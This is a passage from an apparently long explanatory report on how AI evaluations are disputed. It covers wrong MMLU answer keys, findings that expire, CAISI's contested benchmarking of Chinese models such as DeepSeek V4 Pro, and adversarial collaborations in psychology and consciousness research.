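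The researchers could settle 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the answer key was wrong on all 63. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already dealt with 34 of the disputed questions, so 29 of the errors were new.

One question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall but GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

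Agreement between models against a key is a good sign that the key is wrong, but this method misses many errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys the earlier review had corrected, and the models unanimously contradicted the old key on only 34 of them (40%). If the method also caught 40% of the errors outside that review, the 29 new ones would imply about 72 in total, with more than 40 still to find. This estimate is rough because errors in the two groups may not be equally easy to detect.

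The known errors, 85 old and 29 new, affect 2.1% of the questions. A model that answered everything correctly would score about 98%. That matters little when models score 60%, but when the top models are within a point or two of each other, the errors could change which one ranks first.

The 63 errors that Yue and Vance confirmed can't change the ranking of the 12 models, because every model lost the same marks. Errors on questions where the models' answers differ are more serious because they can change the ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions, then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys for the hardest ones. Opus judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed. It flagged another 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No doctors checked these verdicts, and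 models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so the verdicts are weaker evidence than the MMLU corrections.

A company can also exploit real errors in an answer key. If it checks only the questions its model got wrong, corrections can only raise its score. It will miss the questions where the model matched a wrong answer in the key, perhaps because the model had memorised that answer. A fair audit would also check a sample of the answers marked correct and apply the corrected key to every model.

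### Findings that expire

Even a sound test with a correct answer key may give a different result a year later, because the models have changed. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect.

A finding counted as "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. Most of the expired findings were about failures, such as miscounting the letters in a word or giving up a correct answer when challenged.

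In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were made up. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models and found that the models rarely invented references. On a simple reading of Queen and Zou's definition of expiry, the 2023 finding would expire once the rate fell to about 11%.

The findings that held up tended to concern preferences and judgement. Three findings grew stronger, including the tendency of AI judges to favour their own output. A rival therefore now has more reason to object to a judge built on the evaluator's own model.

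Queen and Zou chose well-known findings, so the 44% is not an estimate for AI research as a whole. Famous failures are also obvious targets for developers, who may train a model to handle the published example without fixing the underlying weakness. Re-running the same prompts can't rule this out, but testing new questions of the same kind might.

Some authors invite criticism by describing a result from an older model as if it applied to AI in general. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 article reporting that doctoral students outperform "generative AI" on some kinds of exam question. The article was based only on tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, though it acknowledged this limitation. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends that authors name the system they tested, date the claim, and add later results as new versions rather than quietly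 replacing the old ones.

### What has to be saved

An expired result may still have been correct for the model it tested. If a critic reported in 2023 that a model invented half its references, and a company shows in 2026 that its new model doesn't, both may be right. Someone has to run the old model again to find out whether the original report was mistaken.

| Old model, run again | New model | What probably happened |
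|---|---|---|
| Shows the effect | Does not | The original was right, and models have changed |
| Does not | Does not | The original was wrong, or the set-ups differ |
| No longer available | Does not | New runs alone can't tell |

The problem in the last row is becoming common. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that 10 of the 15 models named in the study could no longer be queried in August 2026. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks the same problem in medical research, and has a column for papers published after the model they tested had been retired.

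The best safeguard is a copy of the model's weights, but only the developer can archive the weights of a closed model. Without a copy, outsiders depend on the evaluator's saved records, which should include the version of the answer key used. They can use these records to check whether the reported result follows from the model's answers, but not whether the model would usually have answered that way.

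Saved answers can reveal a lot. In the self-audit, the researchers found every problem with their own conclusions without collecting any new data.

### Which disputes re-running settled

Re-running the tests settled less than one might expect. In the Apple dispute, a mathematical result showed that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and arithmetic showed which Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. Subject experts corrected the MMLU answer keys after models' answers helped identify the suspicious ones. An opponent can do much of this work without access to the original model.

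New runs were most useful when someone changed one thing that the two sides disagreed about. The Spanish team asked for a few moves at a time to test whether long answers were the problem, and found that they were not the main problem for its model. If the team had repeated Apple's test unchanged, it would probably have seen another collapse, which each side could have explained in its own way.

The remaining disagreement was about what the results meant. More runs won't establish whether following a long procedure by hand counts as reasoning, or which of Astra's two scores is the "real" one. Opponents could agree on the purpose of a test before they run it, but in these disputes they began to discuss it only after the results were public and each side knew which answer it preferred.

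## When a government tests a rival country's model

The US government has a stake in the score when it tests a Chinese model, because the results are used in arguments about trade, security and export controls. None of the governments that tested Llama together had a stake in its score.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model V4 Pro in late April 2026. A week later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of it. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is the American institute from the Llama exercise. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

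CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. Such figures matter in policy debates. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the think tank, puts the American lead at about seven months. He attributes it partly to limits on China's access to computing power, and wants those limits tightened.

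### How nine tests became one number

CAISI combined its results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives every AI model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Different models can be run on different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks together, and lists V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks.

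CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's (3 to the power of 2.3).

| DeepSeek's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
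|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds, which would make the multiple about 14. This is probably the same scale, since the square root of 10 is 3.16 and CAISI may have rounded it to 3. The margin of error matters more than the rounding, because each of the two scores has a 95% margin of 28 points. On the July scale, the multiple could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

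Anyone who recalculates these multiples from the published percentages will get a smaller number. On one coding test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds only 4.5 times as high. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the multiple. Suppose a test has two tasks, and DeepSeek solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. DeepSeek would average 50% and, by the table above, GPT-5.5 would average about 79%, which gives a multiple of only 3.7. An opponent who had only the averages could mistake this for an error by CAISI.

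The method also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so that a model with three times another's odds of solving hacking tasks also has three times its odds of solving maths problems. DeepSeek's results don't fit this pattern.

### Where DeepSeek fell behind

Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows where the gap arises more clearly than comparing it with GPT-5.5, because DeepSeek and Opus were close on most tests. CAISI gave Opus 999 points, 199 more than DeepSeek, which means Opus had about three times the odds of solving a task.

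| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Maths | Public | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | Public | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | Public | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 79% | 74% | −5 |
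| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 46% | 32% (estimate) | −14 |
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held-out | 63% | 46% | −17 |

DeepSeek led on four benchmarks, though chance could explain most of those leads. Its FrontierScience score, for example, has a standard error of 3.1 points. DeepSeek was ahead by an average of 0.7 points across the top six rows, so nearly all of its deficit comes from the three tests at the bottom.

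Two of those three are the held-out tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CAISI used the semi-private questions from ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and a few outside parties may have seen them. PortBench, which CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 hacking puzzles on an Arizona State University platform. It ran DeepSeek on only some of the puzzles, without reporting how many, and used the statistical model to estimate a score for the full set. The estimate depends on the same puzzles being hard for DeepSeek as for other models.

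CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test each count for a fifth of DeepSeek's result because each is the only test of its subject in the table. PortBench counts for a tenth, and each maths test for a fifteenth. DeepSeek did worst on ARC-AGI-2, the hacking test and PortBench, which together carry half the weight. CAISI does not simply average percentages, but simple averages show the effect of its weighting. Opus leads by 4.8 points if all nine tests count equally, and by 7.7 if the five subjects do.

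Either weighting is defensible. Weighting by subject stops three similar maths tests from counting three times, but it also makes one estimated score account for a fifth of the result.

DeepSeek may have done poorly on the held-out tests partly because it had trained on public questions. But it also did badly on the hacking test, whose questions are public. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), leaves out seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks. DeepSeek beat Opus on four of those seven, so the company can't have left those four out to hide a loss to Opus. CAISI's chart gives a different impression because it sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside ones "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models".

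### One coding test, two results

Both sides ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got different results. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8%. CAISI got 74% and 79%. V4 Pro scored almost seven points lower in the American set-up and Opus about two points lower, which widened the gap between them from 0.2 points to five.

DeepSeek used its own scaffold, with up to 500 steps and a context limit of 512,000 tokens. CAISI ran every model in the same open-source scaffold, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per problem. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads counts for 2% every time it is read, plus another 23% the first time.

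Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, and the scaffold feeds the history back to it until the total read reaches 10 million. It has used 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 392,000 weighted tokens. If it had written twice as much, it would have used almost the whole budget.

Giving every model the same token budget treats them equally, but a model that writes at length may run out before it finishes. Both sides tested V4 Pro in its maximum-reasoning mode, which makes it write more. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests prompts, scaffolds and token budgets as the reasons. It did not report how many of DeepSeek's attempts ran out of tokens, a figure that would show whether the budget lowered the score.

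### Eight months, or three to six

The estimates of China's lag answer different questions.

| Estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | V4 Pro's combined score on tests in five subjects is close to that of GPT-5 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | Average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models since 2023 compared with American ones on Epoch AI's own index |

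Epoch AI's figure is an average over about three years, not a measurement of V4 Pro. Its range is wide enough that both other estimates could be right without anything unusual having happened.

DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag covers only reasoning, but McGuire applied it to agents as well. In the company's internal tests on agentic tasks, V4 Pro ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and close to Opus 4.5, from November. That is a lag of five to seven months.

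CAISI also made the disagreement look larger than it was. It wrote that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's researchers had claimed less. In their table, Opus 4.6 beats V4 Pro on 13 of the 21 benchmarks for which both have scores, though some of the margins are tiny.

Reference dates probably account for much of the remaining difference between estimates. To turn a score into months, an evaluator finds an older American model with the same score and counts back to its release. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro, and GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, four and a half months before. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, but the plausible range for GPT-5.2 runs from 148.8 to 157.2. An evaluator using this index could easily match a Chinese model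 to GPT-5 in one test and to GPT-5.2 in another, which would change its estimated lag by four months. Two estimates that far apart may therefore describe almost the same ability.

Observers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the American lead grows, with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which it stays roughly constant. The two use different tests. The gap in points can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If China follows the same path as the US eight months later, and progress speeds up, the US lead in points grows because each eight-month period brings a larger gain.

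### A careful evaluator with a stake in the answer

CAISI took several precautions that a sceptic would want. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check the installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, getting 90% against 90.1%. The match rules out the kind of hosting fault that has lowered other open models' scores.

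These precautions have limits. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so matching DeepSeek's score on it doesn't show that CAISI's scaffold suited the model on long coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the scaffold matters, CAISI's score did not match DeepSeek's. Unless CAISI filed a dated list of its benchmarks somewhere, outsiders have to take its word that it chose them in advance.

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. Some of CAISI's supporters do see it as having a role in the contest with China. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praises its work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". None of this makes the scores wrong, and DeepSeek had an interest in its own scores too. But PortBench is a secret test that one government built and used against a company from a rival country, so DeepSeek can't inspect it for faulty tasks like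 the ones other evaluators have found in public benchmarks.

CAISI's cost comparison is narrow. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits the cost of failures. Because CAISI excluded the more expensive American models that many customers use, the comparison probably understates V4 Pro's price advantage.

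### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of six months, and similar on hacking to Opus 4.6, which is about four months older than GLM-5.2. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI would have had little reason to publish this if it were set on making Chinese AI look weak.

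The drop from eight months to six may not reflect much real progress. CAISI ran eight benchmarks in both evaluations, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of them. The exception was the hacking test, for which CAISI had only estimated V4 Pro's score. CAISI had also changed its tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July figure do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus by the widest margin. Without it, V4 Pro's lag in May might have been shorter too. Fixing the tests before each evaluation stops an evaluator from picking them by their results, but it doesn't make one evaluation comparable with the next.

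Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI replied that the model was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6, citing PortBench, a test that Z.ai can't examine. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

On the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the gap between most leading models on those tests. A less careful evaluator could have used its own prompt and reported that Chinese models were weak at maths.

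CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before its weights were due, so outsiders could not yet download the model and repeat the tests.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
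|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from just one benchmark, ExploitBench, which uses the 41 flaws, and gave the estimate a wider error bar than those for other models. The gap between 0 and 20 flaws is too large to be luck. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven, but differences of that size can arise by chance in so few attempts.

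GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs between the two assessments, from 21.4% in the first, with a standard error of 0.9 points, to 24% in the second. The testers may have changed the set-up or run the model again. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July but quoted Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either it revised the report later or one of the dates is wrong. An opponent who wants to cite or dispute a score needs to know which version it comes from.

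### Who decides what CAISI publishes

CAISI's leadership and its freedom to publish have been in doubt since April 2026. That month, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

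On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order (recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause was not complete.

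In an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a different omission. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study these subjects and publish its findings where appropriate.

By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that it had again stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will shape the findings, while others think being closer to the president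 could bring the centre influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

None of these sources alleges that anyone altered a score, but selective publication can mislead readers even when every score is accurate. If officials released only the evaluations in which Chinese models did badly, the published results would exaggerate the lag. The known cases don't show such a pattern. The GLM-5.2 report was fairly favourable, and findings about censorship would have embarrassed Chinese developers. Still, an opponent can't tell how many finished evaluations CAISI hasn't published.

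### What open weights let an opponent check

DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights under the permissive MIT License, so a critic could repeat some parts of CAISI's evaluation years from now, but not others.

| Part of the evaluation | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| V4 Pro on the seven public benchmarks | Run it again, with CAISI's scaffold and token budgets or with others |
| V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions | Ask ARC Prize, which controls them |
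| V4 Pro on PortBench | Nothing without CAISI's help |
| The American models | Test the public versions, while they remain available |
| The combined scores and the lag | Recalculate them only with each model's result on each task |

The hacking test would be a good place to start, because it counts for a fifth of V4 Pro's combined score and CAISI only estimated the result. Anyone with the necessary hardware could run all 285 puzzles and replace the estimate with a measured score. They could also rerun SWE-bench Verified with a larger token budget to see how much of the seven-point difference disappears. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so running it requires a cluster of expensive chips that a Chinese institute could afford but most individual critics could not.

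PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 together make up 30% of the weighting. The model's open weights don't help an outsider check those scores, though CAISI could at least use cryptographic methods to prove that it had not changed the questions afterwards.

In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its scoring method "in the near future" and a detailed description of PortBench at some later date. Neither seems to have appeared as a separate paper by early December. The July report on GLM-5.2 provides some of the detail, including standard errors, the formula for weighted tokens and a one-page explanation of the scoring. It also discloses that a PortBench score is the highest percentage of hidden checks that a model's program passed. But it doesn't include a sample task or the number of tasks, so an outsider couldn't build a similar test from it.

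It isn't clear whether DeepSeek has publicly answered CAISI's figures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that China had started building a state-led safety benchmark, but the benchmark deals with problems such as data leaks and made-up answers, not with CAISI's results. A Chinese response to a different American report attacked the motives behind it. That report, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at 3 to 12 months and urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation with an editor's note, which describes the alleged threats as a way of lobbying for action against China and says the report does not represent objective fact.

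Good scores would not reassure some American critics of Chinese AI either. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Repeating CAISI's capability tests wouldn't address that concern.

The American results are harder to check than the Chinese ones. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and other closed models with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. Paying customers get the safeguarded versions, which may score lower on hacking. A Chinese institute that wanted to measure the lag the same way would need special access from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests, but CAISI's evaluation gave the Chinese side no comparable access to American models.

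## Studies designed jointly by opponents

CAISI and DeepSeek designed their tests separately, so anyone who disliked one side's results could blame its setup. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results design a single test together and agree on what each outcome would mean before they see any data. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s and have sometimes found out why two laboratories got different answers, but they have rarely persuaded anyone to give up a theory.

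### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published an eight-point protocol after trying the method themselves. Clark, in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, gives a shorter list. Combined, they come to six steps:

1. The two sides write down what they disagree about and what each predicts, and revise the description until both accept it.
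2. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least partly, and says how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
3. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter keeps the written predictions, settles arguments about the design and controls the data.
4. They fix the methods and the analysis, and preregister them.
5. The arbiter or a neutral team collects the data to an agreed deadline, because delays tend to cause quarrels.
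6. Everyone publishes the results together, whatever they are. If the two sides still disagree, each adds a commentary of an agreed length.

Mellers and colleagues also allow the arbiter to publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate, provided the paper describes what happened. They let each side propose one more experiment after the first, because people who dislike a result can usually think of an explanation for it.

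Ordinary disputes lack the second step. Apple's critics brought up the token limit only after seeing the models fail at the puzzles. In a joint study, they would have had to bring it up beforehand, and Apple could have changed the test.

### Why two researchers disagreed about goals

The first published example in psychology concerned whether people are more committed to a goal, and perform better, if they have helped to set it. Miriam Erez's experiments suggested that participation helped, while Gary Latham's suggested that it made little difference. In 1988, Latham, Erez and Edwin Locke reported four experiments that the two rivals had designed together, with Locke as mediator, to find out why their results differed.

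*It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes how Latham and Erez began their joint studies. Each reviewed the other's earlier studies, then they worked with Locke to list everything that might explain the different results. Erez had worked in Israel, and Latham in the United States and Canada. Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's talked to one supervisor or experimenter. Latham also thought that Erez's participants had seen their tasks as less important.

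None of these mattered much. The main cause was the wording of the instructions, a detail that published papers often leave out. When Erez assigned a goal, she briefly told people what score to reach. Latham thanked them for taking part and said the goal was difficult but attainable. In the joint experiments, assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones if the experimenter "sold" them in this way. Four other factors contributed, including the difficulty of the goals and whether people had already set their own.

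Neither Latham nor Erez had made a mistake. They had in effect given the same test with different prompts, as the US and UK institutes did when they tested Llama on reading comprehension. Latham and Erez then ran new experiments to find out which differences between their methods mattered. Two AI evaluators with conflicting scores could test their prompts, scaffolds and token budgets the same way, and much more cheaply, since they wouldn't need to recruit participants.

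The paper also discloses the experimenters' mistakes and ends with a separate comment from each author. Mellers and colleagues had not heard of the paper when they presented the method as their own invention in 2001. After Locke pointed out the earlier work, they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

### Linda the bank teller

Mellers and colleagues took on a dispute about a well-known puzzle. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second answer, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman argued that people judge how well Linda fits their mental picture of each group and forget the logic.

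A later version of the puzzle asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people took this to mean everyone in either group. In one of his experiments, 30% of the participants who saw the phrase asked what it meant. Hertwig predicted that people would stop making the error if the phrase was "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that they wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

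The table shows the average estimate of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Each participant judged only one of these descriptions, so the error appears as a higher average for a combination than for bank tellers alone. In the first and third experiments, participants also judged unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as high school teachers.

| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no fillers) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
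|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

The first result favored Kahneman, because the new wording made no difference. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without the filler, and his wording eliminated the error. Kahneman proposed one with five fillers, which people had to rank before giving their estimates, and the error came back.

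Each extra experiment favoured the man who had proposed it, but because they had agreed to publish all three experiments, readers could see a pattern that neither man had predicted. Hertwig's wording helped people who considered one description alone, but not those who compared it with others. Both men had also agreed beforehand that "who are" would remove the error, and the first experiment showed that it didn't.

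Hertwig conceded that unclear wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman conceded that under some conditions people don't rely on their mental picture. They still disagreed about the rest and wrote separate commentaries. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 replication of the study. The replication found the same error with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. It found no error with a second character, James, so the database records the outcome as mixed.

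### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger project to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole, and the theory's supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

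Planning for a joint test of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace and integrated information, began in 2018. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), co-written by leaders of both theories, set out the design. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

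The theorists helped choose the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but they took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people, using MRI scanners for 120, magnetic sensors for 102, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. At least two laboratories used each method. For the scanner and sensor recordings, the teams refined their analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest, so that they could not tune it to the final results.

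Participants watched for targets in a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. The pictures were easy to see, so that supporters of a failed prediction couldn't blame a weak signal.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | At the back, with the front adding nothing. **Passed**, though the parties had not treated this as a critical test. | The front should represent it too. **Mixed**: the front distinguished faces from objects, but showed little or no sign of which way they faced. |
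| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the picture is there. **Passed**, but information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second. | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears. **Failed**: the second response was missing. |
| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. **Failed**: synchrony was brief. | The front and the visual areas synchronise briefly. **Failed** on the agreed measure, but an exploratory measure found a link. |

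The most serious problem for global workspace theory was the missing second response. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The method could detect such responses, because researchers used it to find them in visual areas, and the front had reacted strongly when the same pictures appeared. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. That evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory predicts synchrony, compared with 472 at the front.

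A theory could also pass on weak evidence. Integrated information theory passed the second test because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, or about 4%, stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded specifically to faces did so. The consortium had chosen lenient criteria, so a theory could avoid failure by succeeding with just one feature, such as category. Opponents who set a pass mark should check how weak a result could still meet it.

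### The quarrel that followed

Ferrante and colleagues published the neutral teams' assessment alongside a response from each camp. They did not declare a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim. They blamed the failed prediction on the shortage of electrodes, and objected that the neutral teams had departed from the agreed rule for choosing which electrodes to analyse. The protocol required activity the whole time a picture was visible, but the final analysis accepted activity during any part of that time. Ferrante and colleagues reported similar results when they included only electrodes that responded to the pictures, but this rule was still looser than the protocol's. Supporters of global workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond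 Cortical Signatures*.

The fiercest criticism came from outside the collaboration. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the paper for the journal in July 2023 and argued that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau posted his review online and then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The signatories complained that researchers had tested only "hand-picked auxiliary components" of the theory, as quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*. The theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

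Lau's side had a point that the experiment tested only each theory's proposal about where in the brain to look for its mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could abandon the location and keep the core. They also acknowledge that other theories share some of the predictions, so a success for one theory could equally support another.

The protocol determined which data the teams would collect, but it could not make anyone accept a verdict. The theorists had agreed on which results would challenge their theories, but not on which would make them abandon those theories. Lau and the other signatories of the letter had not agreed to any of these terms. An AI company could likewise accept a low score on a jointly designed test and still claim that its model has general intelligence, unless it had agreed in advance to withdraw the claim.

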